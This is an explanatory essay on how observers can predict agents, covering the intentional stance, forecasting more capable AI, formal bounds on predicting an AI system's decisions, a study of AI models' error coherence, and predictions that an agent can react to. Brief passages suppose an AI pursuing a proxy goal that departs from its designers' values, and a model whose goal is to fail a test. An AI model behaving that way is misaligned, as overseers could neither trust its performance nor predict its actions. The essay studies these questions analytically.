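A mailroom clerk who knows what a delivery robot is for can predict that it will go round by the loading bay if its map shows the corridor as closed, even if nobody has ever closed the corridor before. The clerk can do this without seeing the robot's travel-time estimates or influencing what it learns. The prediction assumes only that the robot uses the information on its map and is trying to deliver parcels quickly.

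### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the *intentional stance* and compares it with two others. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Laplace imagined predicting the whole universe this way, and a cook does the same on a smaller scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but the method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

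A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A person who watched somebody load a gun knows that it is loaded, but probably does not know how many people in the room wore glasses. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. For example, a person may hold a false belief because a trusted friend passed on a mistake.

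The method usually gives a short list of likely actions. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of them have any merit. If the thirty were equally likely beforehand and the six are equally likely afterwards, knowing that the opponent wants to win reduces the uncertainty from 4.9 bits to 2.6. The method predicts the general kind of action better than its details. It can't predict exactly when a stock trader will buy and sell, or the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may predict confidently that the trader will not buy utility shares today or that the politician will side with the unions.

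Knowing an agent's goals can also let us predict its behaviour well in advance. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats aloud that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner, and will pick up some wine. Anyone in her kitchen can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate every near-collision on the way. The person in the kitchen can ignore these details because the driver will deal with them.

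The intentional stance is worth using when it predicts more than the observer could predict otherwise. It can be applied even to a lectern. One could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and so predict correctly that it will not move. Dennett argues that this adds nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. An engineer does not need the stance for a thermostat, though a householder may find it handy. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety, and suggests asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information available, instead of whether it "is" one.

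The intentional stance fails when a system is not rational enough. Dennett thinks that if a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and two rival interpretations may predict their behaviour about equally well.

### Predicting a more capable agent

A stronger chess player's moves are hard for a weaker player to predict, but the result of the game is not. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives a player who is rated $D$ points above an opponent an expected score of

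$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. A spectator who barely knows the rules can use the formula, and the forecast becomes safer over a longer contest. If no games are drawn, the stronger player has about a 99.9 per cent chance of winning more than half of a ten-game match. The exact moves become harder to predict as the contest goes on. Even a spectator with a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row.

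In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used chess to show that an observer can predict the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. A weak player would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position, because they can only guess the move that looks best to them. But because they believe Kasparov is better, they can predict that he will win. Yudkowsky also described a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

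A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coins behave in the same way, though they are not intelligent. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads. Coins differ from the driver in how they respond to interference. If a cheat turns the first 200 of 1,000 coins to heads, the later tosses will not make up for it, and the expected total rises from 500 to 600. If the police close a bridge, the driver takes another route and still reaches the airport. An observer needs only the odds of each toss to predict the coins, but has to know where the driver is trying to go to predict what the driver will do after the closure.

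To predict what an agent will do, an observer must be right about its goal as well as its ability. An observer who relies only on chess ratings will expect a grandmaster to beat a young niece, and will be wrong if the grandmaster is letting her win.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more pessimistic about predicting minds greater than our own. In a 1993 essay quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". To work out everything a superhuman character would do, a writer would have to be superhuman too. Yudkowsky and others developed this into *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident that it will achieve its goal. This version rejects Vinge's wall, because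 the observer can still predict the outcome.

Other writers have suggested that an observer could predict more. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people will influence the values of the superintelligences they create, and that those values will then largely determine what the world looks like. This argument depends on people giving a system the values they intend, which is far from certain. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what the laws of physics rule out. His approach doesn't depend on controlling a system's values, but physics rules out very few of the outcomes people worry about.

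Prediction is also easier in chess than elsewhere because everyone knows all the legal moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. An observer may correctly predict that such an agent will achieve its goal without being able to list plausible ways for it to do so. We also can't infer the side effects from the goal. If a robot far more capable than we are has the sole goal of delivering parcels by noon, we can expect the parcels on time, but we can't infer that the fire doors will still be shut.

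### A proof that superintelligence is unpredictable

Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

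The argument has some force against a person who tries to predict every decision by thinking it through unaided. Even then, it proves only that the person must get at least one decision wrong, without showing which one or how many. Someone who is right 999 times in 1,000 still cannot make all of the superintelligence's decisions, so the contradiction never arises. Many individual decisions are also easy to predict. A beginner can usually foresee that a world chess champion will recapture a queen when they can do so without losing anything in return.

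The proof also does not rule out statistical forecasts or forecasts of outcomes. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, though not its move on every turn.

Being able to predict an agent's decision also does not make the observer as smart as the agent. A beginner can perfectly predict a chess program's next move by running a copy on the same position with the same settings and random seed, and still be a beginner. The beginner and the copy together play as well as the program, but this does not contradict the definition of superintelligence, which requires only that no *person* be as smart as one. The obstacles to this method are practical. The observer needs the right inputs before the original receives them and enough computing power to finish first, which may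 be expensive if there is no shortcut to the program's output. The copy may also be dangerous to run.

An observer can also predict a smarter agent by knowing something the agent doesn't yet know. For example, a station clerk who has just cancelled the last train can predict that a chess grandmaster walking towards the platform will soon look for a taxi.

Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the gap in intelligence between agent and observer. This heuristic can fail in both directions. A roulette wheel has no intelligence, but observers can't predict where the ball will land. In a game position with one clearly best move, a champion is more predictable than a novice because the novice might overlook it.

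### Two world models behind the same behaviour

An observer who uses the intentional stance has to infer the agent's beliefs and goals, and for a machine the main evidence is often its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can conclude from that evidence about what the agent will do in a new situation.

The agent's *world model* is represented as a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and from hidden background factors. Replacing a variable's equation with a constant represents somebody fixing that variable from outside. The agent need not literally contain such equations, as long as it behaves as if it did. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its model, where utility $Y$ is a number between 0 and 1.

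The key assumption is *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each decision there:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad\text{for every decision } d.$$

Here $V$ stands for all the observed variables, $P_d$ for the real probabilities when the agent takes decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d$ for the probabilities in the agent's model. A well-trained agent may come close to this in its training environment. The observer is assumed to know the same probabilities, which requires the agent to have tried every option at least occasionally, as the robot does on its exploratory trips.

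Now let the environment change in some way $\sigma$. The agent's *preference gap* between decisions $d$ and $d^*$, when it can see the circumstances $c$, is

$$\Delta_{d>d^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d), c] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), c],$$

where $\hat{M}$ is its world model and $do$ marks something imposed from outside. If the gap is positive, the agent prefers $d$. The observer does not know $\hat{M}$, so has to consider every model that fits the evidence. If the smallest possible gap is still above zero, the observer can rule out $d^*$, and the agent is at least weakly predictable.

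The earlier example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here numbered 0 and 1, shows how this can fail. The system's goal is for the treatment to work. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and a second drug would hold it at 1 for everybody. In the table, 1 means the treatment works and 0 means it does not.

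| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | As observed: treatment 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model A: treatment 0 / 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

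Under ordinary conditions, both models give the probabilities in the "as observed" column, and the system prefers treatment 1. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, a system with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but a system with model B switches to treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, because the drug changes nothing for them. Their predictions can differ for the other 60 per cent of patients, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new pressure.

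The same reasoning gives the bounds. Treatment 1 works for both types whose pressure was already 1, which guarantees it a success rate of 0.4. The other patients could add anything from 0 to 0.6, so its rate with the drug lies between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works for only one of those two types, so its rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest possible preference gaps are therefore

$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8.$$

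Both bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the first bound. Model A gives a gap of only −0.6 in the second case, but a third model, which is like A except that treatment 1 also works for type 2, reaches −0.8. The evidence still narrows the range a little, since without it either gap could be as low as −1.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

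Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose that the change sets some variables $Z$ to the values $z$. For each decision $d$, let $q_d = P_d(c, z)$ be the share of past cases with both the circumstances $c$ and the values $z$, let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $u_d = 1 - P_d(z)$ be the share of cases in which $Z$ had other values. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

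$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d + u_d} > \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*} + u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*} + u_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the worst that $d$ could do and the second is the best that $d^*$ could do. Every term comes from past observations. The denominators allow for the possibility that the change also affects how often the circumstances $c$ arise. If the agent has no such circumstances to take into account, as in the medical example, both denominators are 1. If in addition $Y$ is either 0 or 1, the condition becomes

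$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) - P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}1) > 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is how far $d$ has led $d^*$ in cases that already met the new condition, as a share of all cases. The right side is the share of cases that did not meet it. In the example, the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the share that did not meet the condition is 0.6, so the test fails.

Suppose that 95 per cent of a hospital's patients already have a blood pressure of 1. Patients who have this blood pressure and respond to treatment 1 make up 80 per cent of the total, and those who have it and respond to treatment 0 make up 50 per cent. The treatments' effects on the remaining 5 per cent of patients are unknown. Even if treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for only 55 per cent, so the observer can be sure that the system will choose treatment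 1.

The lead cannot exceed the share of cases that already met the condition. If that share is half or less and does not depend on the agent's decision, the observer can never use this test to rule anything out, however much data they collect. In the original example the share was 40 per cent, so the test could not have ruled anything out.

The second theorem covers an agent that is grounded in several environments. Suppose that a new programme will fix both blood pressure and diet. In the original hospital, 40 per cent of patients have the right blood pressure and 70 per cent of those follow the diet, so only 28 per cent meet both conditions and the observer can't rule anything out. Now suppose the system has also learned its treatments' effects in a trial where the second drug fixed everyone's blood pressure and 70 per cent of patients followed the diet. A lead of more than 0.3 among those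 patients is then enough to rule something out. Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from more environments never loosens the bounds and can tighten them. The observer can take the worst case for one treatment from one environment and the best case for the other treatment from another.

The third theorem, the most discouraging, covers the case where the agent learns that the cause of patients' blood pressure has changed, but the observer has no information about how the agent will interpret this. The smallest possible gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the past data. In one model that fits the data, every outcome depends on blood pressure, and an agent with that model could conclude that the change makes treatment 1 fail and treatment 0 work for everybody. Another model could lead it to the opposite conclusion.

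Some information about the new environment can help. In a further example, the hospital will treat older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and the system knows this figure. For patients with that blood pressure, the bounds become −0.55 for preferring treatment 1 and −1 for preferring treatment 0, which still rules out neither preference. These bounds come from the fourth theorem, which is only a sufficient test for predictability, so an agent that fails it may still be predictable.

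These theorems concern what an observer can *prove*. They cover every world model that fits the data, however strange, without assigning probabilities to the models, which Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation. A doctor who knows some physiology may think model A far more plausible than model B, and so give an 85 per cent chance that the system will choose treatment 1, which is a useful forecast but not a guarantee.

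Knowledge about causes can also rule out models. If the observer knows that the system treats blood pressure as unrelated to anything else that affects the disease, patients with a blood pressure of 1 are representative of everyone else. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the system will expect success rates of 1 and 0.5 and choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind, which holds only after accounting for another variable, also tightens the bounds.

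Dennett expected rival interpretations to be a serious problem for simple systems but negligible in practice for human beings. A thermostat's inner state could equally be about the water level in a tank if somebody connected it to different equipment. But as a system gains more senses, knowledge and ways to act, fewer interpretations fit everything it does. The second theorem supports this view, since each additional environment can eliminate models. The medical system has a narrow job and a narrow record, so it is much closer to the thermostat than to a human being.

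### Imperfect agents and proxy goals

Real agents have mistaken beliefs, do not always choose the best option, and may want something slightly different from what the observer thinks. Bellot and colleagues extend their bounds to each case.

If the agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.6 and −0.9. The paper gives −0.55 and −0.88, which it estimated by trying random distributions, a method that can miss the worst case. If an agent notices a difference between two options only when it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, predicting its choice requires the smallest possible gap to be greater than $\lambda$ instead of zero. In the hospital with the 95 per cent share, the smallest gap was 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, so the prediction holds for any threshold below 0.25.

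A *proxy goal* is harder to deal with. The system may have learned to pursue its own measure of health, $Y^*$, which usually but not always agrees with the measure $Y$ that the doctors record. Without any assumption about how the two are related, the observer can rule out nothing. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the doctors record a success, the system also counts it as one with probability at least $\alpha$. The bounds are then

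$$\Delta_{1>0} \ge \alpha P_1(z, Y{=}1) - 1, \qquad \Delta_{0>1} \ge \alpha P_0(z, Y{=}1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, these are 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.18 − 1 = −0.82. Neither expression can rise above zero, even if $\alpha$ is 1, though the values look only slightly worse than before. The assumption limits how often the system overlooks a real success but not how often it counts a failure as a success, and a system that does the latter freely could prefer any treatment.

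The observer therefore needs a second assumption, for example that the system counts at most 10 per cent of recorded failures as successes. In the hospital with the 95 per cent share, treatment 1 then scores at least 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 by the system's own measure. Treatment 0 scores at most 0.595, made up of 0.50 for its real successes, 0.045 for its failures and 0.05 for the patients nobody has observed at this blood pressure. The observer can again predict that the system will choose treatment 1. To predict an agent with a proxy goal, an observer has to know both that the agent values what its designers value and how much else it values.

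The bounds also assume that the causal models have no feedback loops, although an agent's decisions often change the conditions it will face next. They require enough data to know the observed probabilities exactly, and a world model that stays the same. If the agent keeps learning, the observer may be reasoning about beliefs the agent no longer has. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as never giving a certain drug, may ignore expected utility, though such a rule could make it easier to predict.

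### How coherent AI systems are

Both the intentional stance and these theorems assume that a system acts on one reasonably stable set of beliefs and goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this by giving AI models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and examining their mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time, its error is *bias*. If its answers scatter among the options, its error is largely *variance*. The researchers split the total error into these two parts and define

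$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}},$$

with each part added up over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model's mistakes are completely consistent, and a value of 1 that they are completely inconsistent.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were much less coherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

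Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, mistakes on easy questions became more coherent as the models grew, while those on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

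A larger model can have higher error-incoherence and still be easier to predict, because error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent, but variance halves and total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10. An observer who predicts that the model will do the task correctly will be right more often with the larger one.

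The ratio also does not directly measure whether a system has goals. A model that misreads a question the same way every time makes a perfectly coherent error without pursuing a goal. A model whose goal is to fail a test, with no preference among wrong answers, would look incoherent. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that where it has, consistent pursuit of the wrong goal could come to dominate as models improve. These experiments therefore cannot fully support their conclusion that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

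Some incoherence is easy to remove by averaging the answers from $E$ separate attempts. This divides the variance by about $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, as the researchers confirmed with o4-mini on science questions. An observer can predict the average of thirty attempts much better than the answer from any one attempt. But averaging works only if the system can start again each time, and an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't.

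If a system acts inconsistently, a decision that Bellot and colleagues' bounds rule out is unlikely rather than impossible. A system that follows its world model on 95 per cent of occasions and picks at random between two treatments on the rest will give the inferior treatment to one patient in forty. If each of a hundred steps in a long task carries the same risk, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of at least one mistake is 92 per cent. An observer could then confidently predict that a mistake will occur, but not at which step.

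## Predictions that the system can learn of and react to

So far, the mailroom clerk could keep the forecast in a drawer, where the robot couldn't see it. If the clerk has to show it to the robot's camera before the robot reaches the junction, the forecast becomes an input to the robot's policy. The robot might ignore the forecast, do what it predicts or do the opposite. The clerk therefore has to predict how the robot will react to the forecast while still deciding what the forecast should say.

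### The paradox of predictability

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to two numbers. At time $t_1$ the clerk writes down a prediction $P$, which is 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. At a later time $t_2$ the robot takes an action $A$, also 0 or 1. The clerk succeeds if $P = A$. Suppose that the robot reads the slip before it turns, and that it is a *counterpredictive system*, which does the opposite of whatever it learns it will do. Then

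$$A = \text{not-}P, \qquad\text{so success would require}\qquad P = \text{not-}P.$$

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. Whether the slip reads "left" or "right", it sends the robot the other way.

A system does not need a mind or free will to be counterpredictive. Ismael describes a box that flashes its red lamp when somebody enters the prediction "green", and its green lamp when somebody enters "red". *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) gives a computer program of about ten lines that does the same with "true" and "false".

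The robot's turn can still be determined. Suppose the world is deterministic and the clerk writes "left" whenever a problem has no solution. The clerk will then write "left" and the robot will turn right. Anyone who knows the clerk's habit can predict this, including the clerk, who could tell a colleague out of the robot's hearing. But the clerk can't write the correct prediction on the slip, because the robot would then turn left.

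A non-interacting predictor has no such difficulty. Let $U_0$ be the state of the universe at the start. In a deterministic world, it fixes both what the clerk writes and what the robot does:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

The non-interacting predictor works out $A$ and predicts it, so $P^* = A$. Nothing in the world depends on $P^*$, so it can take whatever value is correct. The clerk is correct only if $P = A$, which the two equations do not guarantee. $P$ and $A$ are always equal if the robot obeys every slip, and never equal if it defies every slip.

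More computing power does not help the clerk. If the clerk writes "left", the robot will turn right, so the clerk should write "right", but then the robot will turn left. A faster computer gets through more of these reversals per second, but the clerk still has to write one answer, and the robot will read it and do the opposite. Speed helps only if the clerk can wait until the robot no longer has time to react. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by requiring the prediction at a set time before the action, since a forecast delivered at the last instant hardly counts as a prediction.

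Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people accept some predictions about themselves and defy others, such as when they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. They call this *take-it-or-leave-it control*. To predict what someone will do after hearing the prediction, a forecaster has to know what would provoke them to defy it and whether they will find out about that provocation.

### A system that works out the prediction itself

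Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret will not stop an opponent from reacting to it if the opponent can work out what the prediction is.

Scriven imagines somebody choosing among several options who gains an extra value $u$ from a choice that the predictor did not foresee. If $\bar{u}_i$ is the value of option $i$ when the predictor has foreseen it, the chooser is contrapredictive when

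$$u > \max \bar{u}_i - \min \bar{u}_i.$$

For example, if two options are worth 3 and 5 when foreseen and a surprise adds 4, the worse option is worth 7 as a surprise, which is more than the better option is worth when foreseen. The chooser will therefore always want to avoid the predicted option. Poker players and military commanders are often in this position.

Now suppose that the chooser has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out everything that follows from it. If the information correctly implied that the chooser would take a particular option, the chooser would work this out and take a different one. The predictor therefore cannot derive a correct prediction from that information, even if nobody announces the prediction.

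People can also reveal a prediction by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover the car. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

A chooser who cannot reconstruct the prediction can choose at random, which leaves the predictor a 1 in $n$ chance of being right when there are $n$ options. Adding options then makes prediction harder. In Scriven's Cold War example, an attacker could bomb either of two cities. A defender who puts every missile around one city has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack there, so guessing which city to defend gives about a 37.5 per cent chance of success. If the attacker considers three more cities, this falls to 15 per cent.

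Scriven proposed an experiment to answer the objection that a person would have to do what we predicted if we knew everything about them. Somebody announces at random that Scriven will turn his head left, or that he will turn it right, and Scriven turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to announce left or right, so each random announcement has an even chance of matching the predictor's. The chance that none match in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one announcement that the predictor would have made. The lamp box would pass the same test, and Scriven agreed that a computer could easily be contrapredictive.

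He also concluded that even complete information about the chooser would imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confuses what the information implies with what someone inside the world can derive from it in time to use. In a deterministic world, complete information includes the predictor's own state. It therefore implies both the prediction and the chooser's response, and a non-interacting predictor could work them out.

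Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a different gap in the argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, could both have enough time at once. They call this assumption the *Compatibility Premise*. The predictor must have enough computing time to finish the prediction, or its failure shows only that it was too slow. The avoider must have enough time to duplicate the predictor's calculation.

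The premise can fail if working out a rival's result always takes at least one step more than the rival used. If the avoider uses $a$ steps and the predictor $p$, the predictor can finish only if $p \ge a + 1$, and the avoider only if $a \ge p + 1$. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the two runs out of time. The predictor succeeds if the avoider runs out, but has to guess if it runs out itself.

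For any given avoider, some predictor could then have enough computing time to succeed, and for any given predictor, some avoider could have enough time to escape. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some avoider could escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered giving the avoider as much time as it needed, but the predictor could be given the same, and the two might calculate forever.

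Their reply works against Scriven's version of the paradox but not against the version with the slip, because a robot that reads "left" and turns right doesn't need to duplicate the predictor's calculation.

### Competing explanations

Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that there is strictly no contradiction here. A predictor that is always right can never show its prediction to a working counterpredictive device, because that combination is logically impossible. Dorst thinks we should still prefer an explanation of why it is impossible if we can find one. The explanation Rummens and Cuypers offer is that a prediction made inside the world is a physical event with its own effects. Dorst accepts that the paradox could not arise without this fact, but thinks it does not explain why the predictor and the device cannot coexist.

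Ismael argues that the predictor would need information that fixed the whole future, and that giving this information to a counterpredictive device in advance would be like sending it a message from the future. She compares this to a thought experiment about a rocket that can launch a probe into its own past. The rocket launches the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the probe's arrival turns the switch on, so the rocket launches the probe only if it doesn't. Ismael argues that determinism does not create such loops, because no part of the world can have the total information that fixes the future.

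This explains why no Laplacean intelligence could exist inside the world, but it doesn't explain why the clerk's slip is wrong, since predicting a single turn does not require total information. Dorst makes a similar point about explanations that rely on imprecise measurement, since the device may act well before the predictor's measurements stop being good enough. Ismael gives a better explanation of the slip later in her paper, where a programmer writes a counterpredictive program and then tries to predict its output. The programmer has all the information about the program but must supply its input, which is the prediction. Any inference from what the programmer knows to what the program does therefore depends on the prediction itself. Rummens and Cuypers largely agree with her on this point.

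Dorst prefers an idea from Ismael's earlier work that depends on *Humeanism*, the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future. On this view, what a counterpredictive device does later helps determine what the laws are, so a predictor may be unable to know them before meeting the device. Syrakos objects that the laws are not flexible in this way. The wiring of the lamp box is fixed and known in advance, and this wiring is what makes a successful prediction impossible.

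The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem. He argues, as Takács recounts in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, that even a predictor outside the universe must reach its predictions by some procedure. If a machine inside the universe can run the same procedure on itself, it can do the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The outside predictor then fails too, even though it has not revealed its prediction.

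Takács takes Gijsbers's argument to prove that nobody can ever predict a deterministic system, but in the passage Takács quotes, Gijsbers claims only that the predictor will not succeed "in general". The argument also requires the machine to finish the predictor's whole calculation before it acts, so a machine with a deadline can't use this method against a predictor whose calculation takes longer. Syrakos adds that the halting problem concerns what a program will *ever* do, whereas the lamp box responds at a known time. Rummens considers Gijsbers's example too artificial to tell us much about people. Gijsbers has found a real limit on general methods of prediction, but the clerk's problem with the slip is much simpler.

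Syrakos uses a row of falling dominoes to show why a prediction can fail when making it affects the outcome. A player must predict whether the last domino will fall by putting a heavy block in one of two slots. Using the near slot counts as predicting a fall, but the block then props the domino up. Using the far slot counts as predicting that the domino will stand, but the block then lets it fall. Without the word "predict", the instruction is to prop up the domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. Nobody would expect the player to do either, or conclude from the failure that dominoes are unpredictable.

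Syrakos therefore denies that the paradox reveals any freedom in a deterministic world, although he would like people to have a free will that physics does not determine. Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, since a simple machine can defy predictions. It is not necessary either, because someone who helps a neighbour mend a shed, as everybody expected, may still be acting freely. But they suspect that the ability to accept or reject a prediction is part of what we mean by free action, and Ismael thinks this ability comes close to the freedom that people feared determinism would take away. Syrakos's argument does not refute these more modest claims. All these writers accept that a deterministic system can override a prediction, so their disagreement is about what to call freedom.

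### A contest with a predictor that reads brain activity

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin tested how late a person can still defy a prediction. Their paper, *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, describes a game against a computer. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They scored points if they pressed it before a red light appeared.

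*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment with three phases. In the first, a red light came on at random, and the researchers used recordings of brain activity to train a program to recognise the *readiness potential*, a signal that builds up in roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement. In the second, the program monitored brain activity for this signal and turned on the red light when it predicted a press. In the third, the participants knew about the program and tried to outwit it.

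The red light revealed the prediction and gave the participant a reason to make it false. Participants could cancel the movement if the light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it appeared after that point of no return, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether someone has passed it.

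This gives a rough figure for the last-instant forecasts that Rummens and Cuypers excluded. A person who is told half a second ahead that they will move their foot can still prove the prediction wrong. In the last tenth of a second they no longer can, but by then there is very little left to predict. The figure applies to a quick, unimportant movement, and somebody who learns of a prediction about next month's holiday has far longer to change their mind.

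When the light came on and the foot stayed still, the person might have cancelled a movement, or the program might have raised a false alarm. Some participants might also hope to beat the program by moving without producing the signal. Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021), in *Suppress Me if You Can*, showed people the size of their readiness potential after each movement and asked them to find a way to make it smaller. They found no evidence that people could learn to do this. Knowing which signal a predictor uses may therefore not be enough to hide that signal, even for someone who can still cancel the movement.

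### When an announced prediction can be true

Most people who hear a forecast adjust their behaviour without either obeying the forecast or doing the exact opposite. A forecaster who knows how they adjust can allow for it. In 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and a paper on election forecasts by Herbert Simon showed that a public prediction can be correct even though the public reacts to it.

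Suppose that a candidate looks likely to win, and that the further ahead the polls put her, the more of her supporters stay at home. If a newspaper publishes the forecast that she will get a share $p$ of the vote, her actual share will be

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.4p.$$

A forecast of 60 per cent gives her 56 per cent, so the newspaper is wrong by 4 points. The forecast that comes true is the *fixed point*, where $f(p) = p$:

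$$p = 0.8 - 0.4p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.8}{1.4} \approx 0.571.$$

If the newspaper publishes 57.1 per cent, supporters react to that figure and she gets 57.1 per cent.

Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A share of the vote must lie between 0 and 1, so $f(0)$ is at least 0 and $f(1)$ is at most 1. The difference $f(p) - p$ is therefore at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

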